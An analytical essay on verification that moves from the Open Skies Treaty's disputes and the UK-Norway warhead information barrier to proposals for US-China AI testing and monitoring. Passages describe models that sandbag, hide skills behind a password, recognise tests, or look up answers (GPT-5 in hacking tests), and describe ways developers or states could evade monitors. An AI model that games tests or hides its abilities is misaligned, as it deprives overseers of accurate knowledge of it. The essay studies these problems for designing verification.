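Each government could cite a figure in its favor. The State Department counted nearly three times as many American flights over Russia as Russian flights over the United States. Russia's foreign ministry calculated that Russia had made 646 flights over other members and accepted 449, according to Xinhua's *Russia officially withdraws from Open Skies Treaty* (2021).

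### Kaliningrad and Georgia

Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed enclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km. The United States called this a violation because the treaty opens each member's whole territory. JURIST's *Russia departs from open skies treaty following US withdrawal* (2021) reports that Russia denied breaking the treaty and argued that the United States restricted flights over Alaska even more. Russian officials also said that a long Polish flight in 2014 disrupted civilian air traffic in the enclave.

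The treaty's text gives Russia some support. A member may set a separate maximum distance for a detached region less than 600 km from its mainland, such as Kaliningrad. But the member must specify that distance in an annex, and the original annex does not list Kaliningrad, though it does list Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The American reading therefore seems stronger.

The other dispute was over whether Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, were countries. Russia recognised them as independent states in 2008. Under the treaty, planes must stay at least ten kilometres from the border of any state that is not a member, and in 2010 Russia rejected an American and Romanian flight plan that came closer than that to Abkhazia. Every other member considered Abkhazia part of Georgia, which belonged to the treaty, so in their view the rule did not apply. Georgia responded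 in 2012 by refusing all flights over its territory that involved Russia.

This disagreement eventually stopped all treaty flights in 2018. The members allocate each year's flights by consensus. In October 2017 Russia asked for a flight over Georgia, and Georgia refused to approve the allocation for 2018. Flights could resume in 2019 only because Russia dropped its request.

In January 2018, the United States began restricting the length of Russian flights and their use of some airfields. It said these measures complied with the treaty and would encourage Russia to comply as well.

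### The 2018 certification dispute

In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 countries examined a new Russian plane, the Tu-214, and its digital camera at Kubinka airfield near Moscow. Every delegation except the American one signed the report. According to TASS's *US refuses to certify Russian plane for Open Skies Treaty inspections*, Sergei Ryzhkov, the head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, said the leader of the American delegation had given no reason and had cited "direct instructions from Washington". Ryzhkov accused the Americans of putting politics first and of resenting Russia's technical lead.

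American officials gave a more ordinary explanation. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators the government had needed to consult more technical experts. About a week after refusing, the United States agreed to certify the plane. *US reverses course, certifies Russian Open Skies aircraft* (Defense News, 2018) quotes an official who credited "an extensive review and inspection process" with allies and partners.

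Neither account is easy to confirm, because the United States never published its reasons for the delay. The members had already approved the camera for two other Russian aircraft in 2016, which makes a serious technical objection less likely. But experts could reasonably have had new questions about how it worked in a different plane.

### The American and Russian withdrawals

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, and left that November. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russia's limits on flights near Kaliningrad and Georgia and its refusal to allow a joint American and Canadian flight in September 2019. He also alleged that Moscow appeared to be using pictures from the flights to plan missile strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*.

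Members may use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, but nobody can check how a military planner uses them. Pompeo's allegation was therefore plausible and almost impossible to prove. The pictures probably gave Russia little extra help, because it could buy satellite images that were at least as sharp. President Joe Biden, who had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, partly because Russia had not returned to compliance.

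Russia worried that the remaining members, most of them American allies, could pass pictures of its territory to Washington while American territory was closed to Russian planes. Moscow asked them for written guarantees that they would not share the data with the United States or prohibit flights over American bases in Europe. The foreign ministers of 16 members, including France and Germany, rejected the request and proposed further talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*. Russia's delegate claimed to have "clear evidence" that Washington had demanded signed promises from its allies to keep sharing the data with it.

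Russia left the treaty on 18 December 2021. NATO had urged it to reconsider and return to full compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*. The Russian foreign ministry calculated that the area open to flights would shrink by about 80% without Russia and the United States, according to TASS's *Zone of Treaty on Open Skies will decline by 80%* (2021).

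### Whether the technical scheme failed

The cameras and film seem to have worked as the negotiators intended. Neither government appears to have shown publicly that the other altered a picture or hid a forbidden sensor on a certified plane. Flights continued in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. When Russia left the treaty, its foreign ministry still said the treaty had created opportunities for "an objective and unbiased assessment" of members' armed forces. This is fairly good evidence, since a government leaving a treaty has a reason to belittle it, though Russia also had a reason to praise the treaty because it wanted to blame the West for its loss.

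The two sides mostly argued about where planes could fly and who could have the photographs. Joint certification could make the measurements credible, but it could not settle whether Abkhazia was a country or stop an ally from passing on a photograph. The treaty's commission considers compliance questions, but it decides by consensus, so an accused country can block a finding against itself.

Politics was part of the cause, but the treaty's rules also allowed small disputes to do a lot of damage. One country could ground another's plane by withholding a signature, and two could halt flights for all 34 members. The consensus requirement probably made it easier for rivals to join, since neither could be outvoted. But a scheme with the same cameras could have kept the previous year's allocation whenever members failed to agree on a new one. The treaty has such a rule for disputes over a particular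 member's allocation, but it did not prevent the stoppage.

The members were also slow to update their equipment. Commercial aerial photography firms began replacing film with digital cameras in about 2000, but the treaty's members did not agree on rules for certifying digital cameras until 2010, and Russia had the first one certified in 2014. By then, commercial satellites were making the flights less valuable to the countries that needed them least. In September 2018 Senator Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, said of the missing year's pictures that the United States could "live without that data", but that the loss hurt 32 other countries.

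### Measuring a secret object

Open Skies members could share their pictures because they had limited the cameras to details they were willing to reveal. Inspectors trying to confirm that a container held a nuclear warhead would have a harder problem, because the radiation they measured could also reveal the warhead's design, and the recognised nuclear powers have promised not to help other countries build one.

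An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. It takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows inspectors only whether the object passed. Britain and Norway began developing one together after a meeting in 2007. The British participants included the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, and the Norwegian participants included a defence research institute, according to Mykkeltveit (2012). Because Norway has no nuclear weapons, the British could not tell their Norwegian partners what information the device was protecting.

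Britain and Norway agreed on a design for the barrier, and each built a prototype. Hoibraten (2011) reported that they kept it simple, used cheap commercial parts and ran it on batteries. A simple device is easier to check, and batteries avoid a power cable that could carry data out. In June 2009 the two countries tested the prototypes at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspectors, according to the UK government (2010). A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. The partners later developed the barrier to check the ratio between two forms of plutonium, which helps show whether the material is suitable for weapons.

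The host fears that the device will leak secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to pass an empty box. The inspectors would like to take the device apart after the measurement, but the host would refuse because the device's memory might still hold secrets. One solution is to make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to dismantle.

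Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspectors use one and take apart two others, recognising any that are rigged. If the host rigs all ten, the inspectors will certainly catch it. The host has the best chance of cheating undetected if it rigs three, which gives a 17.5% chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and take apart only unaltered ones. But it would also have a 53% chance of being caught. A host that feared the consequences would probably not take that risk, and the inspectors could improve their odds by taking apart more devices.

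Random choice works less well if both sides miss the same flaw, for example in a commercial chip that neither made. Hoibraten accepts that a barrier is only as good as the trust the parties place in it. Because Britain and Norway are allies, their work is much better evidence that engineers can agree on a design than that rivals would rely on it. They have run exercises with university participants from six countries, including Russia and Egypt, to study how inspectors gain confidence, according to NTI's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, but students have no real warheads to protect.

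An information barrier also removes one of the main advantages of Open Skies, which is that a third country can study a photograph years later and reach its own conclusion. With only a "pass" result, that country must trust that the device gave an accurate result at the time.

### The counterparts in AI testing

Most parts of an observation flight have a rough counterpart in a test of an AI model.

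| Arms control | AI testing |
|---|---|
| Camera | Software that gives the model tasks and tools and records what it does |
| Limit on resolution | Limit on how difficult and revealing the tasks are |
| Minimum height | Limit on attempts and computing power |
| Calibration target | An open-weight model that both countries have already tested |
| Joint certification | Experts from both countries examine the software and try it on that model |
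| Search before the flight | Check that nobody has changed the software since certification |
| Host's right to supply the plane | Testing on computers that the developer controls |
| Monitors on board | Staff from both countries watching the test |
| Duplicate film | Duplicate logs of the prompts, answers and actions |
| Information barrier | A result that shows only whether the model crossed a threshold |

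Some of this would be easier with software than with aircraft. Inspectors need hours and an X-ray machine to search a plane, but a computer can calculate a short fingerprint of a program in seconds, and changing even one character of the program changes the fingerprint. Digital logs can be copied perfectly. Chinese and British testers already use some of the same software.

The treaty's limit on sensor resolution is a useful precedent for protecting trade secrets in AI testing. If an agreement banned models that could complete 20 steps of a simulated cyberattack, testers could end the test at step 20 instead of running a 32-step attack. They would learn whether a model had reached the limit but not how much further it could go, so the developer would not have to reveal how far ahead of its competitors it was.

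The comparison with a plane's height works less well. Giving a model more attempts or more computing power is like flying lower, because it brings out abilities that a quicker test would miss. But nobody has a formula for this effect as reliable as the one experts use to calculate how a camera's resolution changes with height. Reference models also have no equivalent to the bars of known width on a calibration target. They can show that two laboratories get the same score, but not that the score measures how dangerous a model would be in the world.

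An information barrier could protect both a developer's secrets and the test questions, but testers often need to see how a model got its result. A device that showed only the final score would have hidden the fact that GPT-5 looked up answers in the US centre's hacking tests.

### Models that hide their abilities and questions that leak

A camera can photograph a missile base as it is, but an AI evaluation depends on how the model performs. Soldiers can mislead observers with covers or decoys, but observers can see a cover and ask about it. An AI model that fails a hacking task may be unable to do it, or it may have refused, or its developer may have trained it to fail. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. The score can look the same in all these cases.

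Two honest teams using the same certified testing software could get different results because one was better at drawing out a model's abilities, whereas two crews using the same certified camera at the same height should take very similar pictures. Certification would have to cover the testing method as well as the software, and even then it could hardly cover the testers' skill.

Sharing a test also damages it more than sharing a camera does. Russian engineers could spend days studying an American camera without making Russian bases harder to photograph, but a developer that learns the test questions can train its model on them. Suppose an agreement bans any model that solves more than half of 100 hacking tasks, and a new model could really solve 60. If its developer has seen 30 of the tasks and trained the model to fail them, it will solve only about 42 of the other 70 and avoid the ban.

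Under Open Skies, every member can get the pictures. Giving every party the full logs of an AI test would reveal the test questions to all of them, and in a biological test it could also spread dangerous instructions. Testers could replace the questions after each use, but experts from both countries would have to certify the new ones, and any of those experts could leak them.

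## Designs for AI testing that rival states could share

A computer could run an AI test without letting anyone from either country see both the model and the questions, which would keep the questions from leaking. This is one of many ideas researchers have proposed for checking an AI agreement between rivals. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and ten colleagues from the United States, China and Europe sort such ideas into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. They consider the three complementary but not equally mature, and expect that finding arrangements the United States and China could both accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies.

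Shih and colleagues also examine how to turn a broad goal for AI into a concrete claim that someone can check. Nobody can check a promise that a model is "safe". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three more practical examples: that a set of chips is running models and not training them, that the model running on them is the one that passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in persuading governments that such claims can be checked.

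The paper is not an official proposal, but people in both countries want governments to prepare for verification. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 article by Dong, a Tsinghua University scholar, opened with the British institute's report of unauthorised actions by AI agents. The Institute for Progress, in Washington, recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about access, verification and security could easily disrupt the talks.

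### How much each approach relies on people

The most obvious form of oversight is to send inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China send human auditors to monitor each other's leading AI companies. Most of these companies already record their employees' screens, so the auditors would have plenty to examine. This design does not reduce the need to trust people, because an auditor who could see everything would catch most violations but could also take home most of the company's secrets.

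Auditors are one option among many. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check whether limits on research are being followed, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher acknowledges that some are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. A search warrant, for example, would reassure a rival state only if that state trusted the court.

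Proof-based methods replace the inspector with mathematics and a computer. The most detailed proposal comes from a report that Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a test that would work roughly like this:

1. The developer calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and gives it to the other country. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the model.
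2. The developer sends the model, encrypted, to a data centre in a third country. Both rivals have inspected this data centre and continue to monitor it.
3. The other country sends its test questions there, also encrypted.
4. Both sides read the program that will run the test, and the developer can refuse to run it.
5. A computer checks that the model matches its fingerprint, runs the test and releases only the result.

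The fifth step uses confidential computing, a feature of some chips that hides data even from the people operating the machine. Lawfare contrasts this kind of technique with older inspections, in which people had to look at sensitive things directly. With confidential computing, no inspector sees the model, so nobody has to trust an inspector to keep its details secret.

But the two countries would still have to trust the chip. Nvidia, an American company, makes the H100, which offers confidential computing. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in another chip, the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask for simpler, older chips that engineers from both countries could examine,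 even though the tests would run more slowly.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip. It shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data, and anyone can check it on their own computer. In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that such proofs needed far too much computing power for large-scale use, and doubted that the proofs could answer every question an agreement would raise.

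An automated test may also give an ambiguous result. Harack and colleagues suggest calling in a human assessor, who would examine the material in a sealed building and send out one bit per judgement, meaning "complies" or "does not comply". The assessor could signal it with a flag that both sides can watch from outside. Because the assessor would still know the secrets afterwards, they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or major AI company, or in extreme cases spend years in isolation. Harack and colleagues consider such isolation unworkable in most situations.

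### Recording what a data centre does

Infrastructure-based methods put measuring equipment in or around the data centre. In Harack and colleagues' version, devices on the network calculate fingerprints of the data passing between machines. The developer later reveals the data to a computer in the neutral data centre, which checks that the data matches the fingerprints and that the work followed the rules.

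If neither country trusts the other's device, each could install its own on the same cable. Both devices would calculate fingerprints of the data, but only the developer's would keep a readable copy. A mismatch would show that at least one device was faulty or rigged, and a third device from another country would help show which. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a simpler version in which one gateway records what passes between a data centre and the outside world.

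Engineers are now trying parts of this. Amodo is building a pilot, on a rack of Nvidia chips, that repeats a data centre's calculations to check whether they match what the operator declared. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test bed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results even when a check fails. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets several alternative targets for checking that chips are not secretly training a model, such as accounting for more than 95% of their computation, but its author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

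### Six layers of checks

The US centre and its counterparts would do only part of verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did the developer produce its models in the way it declared? Do the models have the properties the rules require? Has the developer accounted for all the computing in its known data centres? Is anyone hiding other data centres? Today's evaluators mostly answer the second question.

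Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely independent layers of checks that could answer all four questions. The table also lists whom a rival would still have to trust.

| Layer | How it works | Whom a rival still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | The companies that design and make the chips |
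| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with what the developer declared | Its own engineers, who must be able to find a rigged device |
| Sensors | Power meters and other sensors help to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | The people who install and guard the sensors |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations confidentially | Employees willing to defy their own government |
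| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Interviewers who can spot a rehearsed answer |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Only its own agencies |

Baker and colleagues believe that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. But the first three, which rely least on people's honesty, are the least ready, and a determined cheater could probably evade them until engineers make substantial progress. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on people.

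Several weak layers of verification can add up to a fairly strong one. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and those chances were independent, at least one would expose it 78% of the time. The 40% figure is invented, and the chances would probably be related, because a government that frightened its engineers out of whistleblowing would also have frightened them before their interviews.

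### What the technical proposals leave open

Most of this work is about how to check a claim rather than who should check it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement, states that it does not cover how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. It adds that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become obstacles before technical ones do. Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution is desirable.

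Verification can be direct or indirect. In direct verification, a rival state or an international body examines the developer itself. In indirect verification, the US centre might test American models and a Chinese body Chinese ones, while outsiders judged whether each was doing its job. The Financial Action Task Force, an international anti-money-laundering body to which both countries belong, already has experts from member countries assess other members' systems.

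Governments under inspection would generally prefer indirect verification because it keeps foreigners further from their secrets, while inspecting governments would prefer direct verification because it is more reliable. Indirect verification could easily become self-reporting, which does not replace external oversight, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). If the Chinese body tested a model badly, an outsider who saw only its paperwork might not notice.

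Whichever version governments chose, they would need to limit the partiality of the people involved. The table compares six remedies.

| Remedy | Partiality it reduces | What it leaves | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational teams | One country's officials deciding alone | Members' loyalty to their own governments | People from every bloc may learn the secrets |
| Rotation | Attachments that staff form in the job | Loyalties they had before they joined | More people learn the secrets over time |
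| Joint control of data | One side altering or passing on the records | Disputes over what the records mean | Low, because neither side can read them alone |
| Separate treaty staff | Security agencies using inspections for their own purposes | The institute's country still has a stake in the result | High if the separation fails, which a rival could not easily see |
| Third-state host | Either rival's advantage on its own territory | The host's alliances and trade | Another country's spies are close to the data |
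| Non-governmental testers | Direct orders from a government | Funders, clients and national law | Weaker protection against theft |

### Why multinational teams need quotas

Choosing a team by lot prevents anyone from packing it, but can still give one bloc a majority. Suppose an inspectorate has 30 inspectors, ten each from an American-led bloc, a Chinese-led bloc and a group of unaligned countries, and draws a team of five at random. Of the 142,506 possible teams, 27,252 have at least three inspectors from the American-led bloc, and the figure is the same for each of the others. Two blocs can't both have a majority, so some bloc has one in 81,756 teams, or 57%.

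One of the two rival blocs, China's or the American-led one, would have a majority on the team in 38% of random draws. Each bloc would have nobody on the team in 11% of draws. These imbalances would even out over many inspections, but a government accused after a single inspection would look at who was on that team.

Fixed quotas would keep an inspection team balanced, for example with two inspectors from each rival bloc and one from an unaligned country. But if each pair backed its own side, the fifth inspector would decide every disputed case, giving both sides a reason to flatter or threaten that person. Requiring four votes out of five would prevent this, but would let either pair block a finding. The inspectors could avoid voting by reporting only what they measured, as inspectors did under New START, and leaving the verdict to someone else.

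### Rotation and joint control of data

Rotation works best against loyalties that develop slowly, such as an inspector's friendship with the engineers he visits every month, but it does little about an inspector who arrives with instructions. Governments could also rotate the job of team leader, but if the timetable were fixed, each developer would know when a friendly leader was due and could time a risky release to match. Drawing the leader's name by lot shortly before each inspection would prevent this.

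The opposite policy, keeping fewer inspectors for longer, would better protect secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest a compromise in which inspectors see the most sensitive material early in their service and then move to less sensitive work. By the time they leave, what they know about the most advanced models should be out of date.

Rival states can use encryption to control data jointly. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre whose equipment encrypts every outgoing file with two keys, one held by each rival. Either side could store a copy, but neither could read it without the other. This design would have prevented the arrangement in Iraq, where the NSA held the intercepts and decided what inspectors could see.

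Requiring both rivals' keys also lets the accused country refuse to unlock the evidence. If a neutral body held a third key and any two of the three could open a file, neither rival could block access alone. But the neutral body could then open files with either rival's help, so the rules might allow this only after a formal accusation and require the equipment to notify all three key-holders whenever a file is opened.

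### A separate treaty staff inside a national institute

The US centre could create a unit that worked only on the agreement. Its staff would need their own computers, budget and offices, and could not take part in TRAINS, the taskforce that connects the centre with the defence department and the NSA. Security agencies could send the unit tips but would receive no information in return, as under UNMOVIC's one-way rule. Staff who left the unit might have to wait two or three years before taking a security job.

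A separate testing unit inside the centre is probably the cheapest remedy, and the centre could start without waiting for a treaty. But the unit would lose much of the centre's testing expertise, because the people who know most about real cyberattacks would work outside it. It would also still answer to the centre's director, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing staff answered to commissioners who were also responsible for promoting nuclear power.

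A rival would have trouble checking the separation. It could ask for a log of every copy of its data, or for the right to inspect the unit's computers, but neither would reveal what staff passed on in conversation. The separation would therefore be more convincing if the unit held little worth passing on, for example if the tests ran on a jointly controlled computer and the unit received only the results.

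### Singapore, Switzerland and the problem of a neutral host

A third country could host the inspectorate, the shared data centre or both. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral state one of the best places for the data centre. Nothing would go in or out without both rivals' agreement. The host could seize the building by force, so each rival might reserve the right to wipe the computers' memory without asking the other. Data centres in several countries would prevent any one host from demanding concessions by threatening to close the only one.

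Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and its engineers have relevant experience because it helped lead all three of the allied network's joint tests. But Singapore belongs to that network, China does not, and the American military uses Singapore's bases. Beijing might accept a testing site in Singapore but object to Singaporean testers.

Switzerland has been neutral by treaty since 1815 and already hosts many UN bodies in Geneva. But from 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged code machines to more than 100 governments, though never to China. More recently, Russia has questioned Swiss neutrality because Switzerland joined European sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

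Crypto AG's customers trusted the company because it was Swiss, and they could not inspect the inside of its machines. If American and Chinese engineers had both inspected all the equipment at a shared AI testing site, it would matter much less whether they trusted the host. The host's main job would be to secure the site, admit both sides on equal terms and maintain the power supply.

### Non-governmental testers

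A private or academic tester does not formally answer to a government and may find it easier to talk to both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests unofficial dialogues for less sensitive exchanges about how to test for dangerous abilities.

Rival AI companies have considered testing each other without a neutral body. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Each company would have had the skill and the motive to find the other's mistakes. But the models were already public, and the companies shared a government and a legal system. If agreement was still hard, two governments would find it much harder to exchange secret models.

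Most non-governmental testers, including Concordia AI and Neo Research, would be poor choices to hold a secret model. They would be more useful for writing test methods, checking the statistics or publishing a second opinion on results that both governments had agreed to release.

### Sealing the questions in advance

Two rivals that do not trust each other's tests could each write half of a shared test. Suppose each country prepares 200 hacking tasks and adds a long random number to each task's file. Before anyone tests a model, each country publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of every file. The random number prevents the other side from guessing a short task and confirming the guess by comparing fingerprints.

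After the test, neither country can drop tasks that gave an unwelcome result or add harder ones, because the changed set would not match the published fingerprints. The US centre could already use this method. If it had published a fingerprint of its benchmark list for DeepSeek V4, it could have proved later that it chose the tests in advance. This would have taken almost no effort and would not have revealed the tests.

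A sealed task could still be unfair, so the two countries compare a model's scores on the American and Chinese sets. Suppose each set has 200 tasks and the model can solve about 20% of tasks like these. Its score on each set will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of about four points, so chance alone would produce a gap above eight points only about one time in 20. If the model solved 16% of the American tasks and 28% of the Chinese ones, the two countries should suspect that one set was harder or that someone had skewed it.

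Testing a model from each country helps distinguish these explanations. If both models do 12 points better on the Chinese tasks, the Chinese set is probably just easier. If only the Chinese model does, its developer may have seen the tasks, or the tasks may suit the way Chinese companies train their models. Under an agreement that banned models with strong hacking abilities, a developer that had seen the tasks would be more likely to train its model to fail them, so an unusually low score on its own country's set would be more worrying. Comparing the two models' gaps requires a wider margin, about 11 points if their results are unrelated.

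The method usually misses small biases. If one country made its set of tasks four points harder, the gap would exceed the eight-point threshold only about 16% of the time. Lowering the threshold to four points would take 800 tasks from each side, and good hacking tasks are slow and expensive to write.

Each country could also ask to open a random sample of the other's tasks. If 20 of the 200 tasks were rigged, a country that opened 20 would have an 89% chance of opening at least one rigged task. The 180 unopened tasks would stay secret and could be used again. But inspectors may not recognise a rigged task, because it can look reasonable and still favour one country's models.

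### Tests that teach or spy

A rival could learn how to do harm from shared tests, especially in biology. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) take this kind of risk seriously in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, along with the risk that cooperation exposes sensitive information. They still judge verification mechanisms and shared protocols suitable for cooperation between rivals.

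Two countries could share a testing protocol that sets how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to score its answers, while each keeps its biological questions encrypted. Testers could also use a harmless microbe in place of a dangerous one, if the two require similar laboratory skills. Any sample of questions decrypted for inspection should exclude biology or go only to a few specialists from both countries. This would make a rigged biology test harder to catch, but the tradeoff is probably reasonable.

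A rival state could also use secret tests to spy on a model. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that checks whether a military AI model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The rival would discover a weakness from the score alone. The developer's country would want to inspect the questions for such tricks, but the rival would not want to reveal the questions.

The report suggests letting assessors from neutral states look at both sides' material, or replacing a randomly chosen part of a secret test with public questions to see whether the test still behaves as its author declared. Neither method would be foolproof. Leaving military models out of the agreement would be the simplest protection, but a country could then move its most dangerous work into the armed forces.

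### Models that recognise a test

Sealed questions do not help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. A developer could also train a model to hide a skill until someone types a password. Harack and colleagues doubt that even skilled people with full access would always find such a hidden skill, and they treat any test score as a minimum for what a model can do.

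One proposed check is to examine how the developer made the model. Verifiers could use the developer's training method to train small models on data they already knew, then estimate how capable the large model should be. If they predicted a score of 60% on the sealed tasks and the model scored 20%, the developer would need to explain the gap. The check would require access to the training code, which some companies guard as closely as the model itself.

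Another option is to compare the test with ordinary use. If network devices had recorded a sample of the model's work, a computer in the neutral data centre could search that sample for skills or behaviour that the test had missed. Companies would worry about their customers' privacy, and the search would find a hidden skill only if the model had used it in the recorded sample.

Rules that do not depend on a model's behaviour avoid the problem. Harack and colleagues suggest capping model size below that of the smallest model experts believe could be a serious threat. Verifiers could then measure computing power instead of testing the model. But the cap would ban many harmless models, and it would have to fall as developers learned to make smaller models more capable.

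Looking inside a model for hidden skills is not yet a reliable alternative. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the methods are not mature enough to give conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

### Stolen weights

A data centre that held the best American and Chinese models would be a very attractive target. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was thought able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and that securing one would take years of intense work. Keeping the computers off the internet would help, but it would make it harder for the two countries to monitor them from home.

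States could instead send the test questions to the developer's country and run the test there. The questions would then be more exposed than the model's weights. This is probably the better arrangement for a first agreement, because a country can write new questions but cannot take back a stolen model. It would work poorly if every test leaked, since a developer could soon train its models to fail whole families of tasks.

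Open-weight models avoid this difficulty, so an early agreement could begin by testing released models from both countries with the same sealed questions. American companies would have to provide access to their closed models, but only to versions already on sale.

### A different model from the one in use

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and then run a more dangerous one. Fingerprinting models is the first protection against this. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a possible rule that would allow only models on an approved list to run, even inside the company that made them. A model might have to pass a standard set of tests to get on the list. Equipment in the data centre would then have to show that the model on its chips was on the list.

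Verifiers could check whether a developer used only the approved model by taking a random sample of recorded answers, giving that model the same prompts and comparing the results. If the developer used an unapproved model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. The same model can give slightly different answers on different equipment, so verifiers would have to accept small differences, and a cheating developer could try to stay within that margin.

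Ordinary updates would cause more trouble than deliberate fraud. Even a trivial correction completely changes a model's fingerprint, and companies update their models often. Retesting every version would be slow, but exempting small changes would let a cheater add a dangerous skill gradually over several updates. Verifiers could retest every large change and a random selection of the small ones.

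A test result also depends on the tools a model can use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that a finding apply only to the service and conditions the verifier examined, not to a developer or family of models in general. A model that passed the sealed hacking test while working alone might fail if its developer later gave it better software and a hundred copies of itself to work with.

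All of this applies only to data centres that the verifiers know about. A country could run a forbidden model at an undeclared site, which would have no approved list or network devices. Baker and colleagues would look for such sites mainly through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, supplemented by satellite images. If American spies found one in China, the US government would have to decide how much of its evidence to show the inspectorate, and the Chinese government would probably say it was fabricated.
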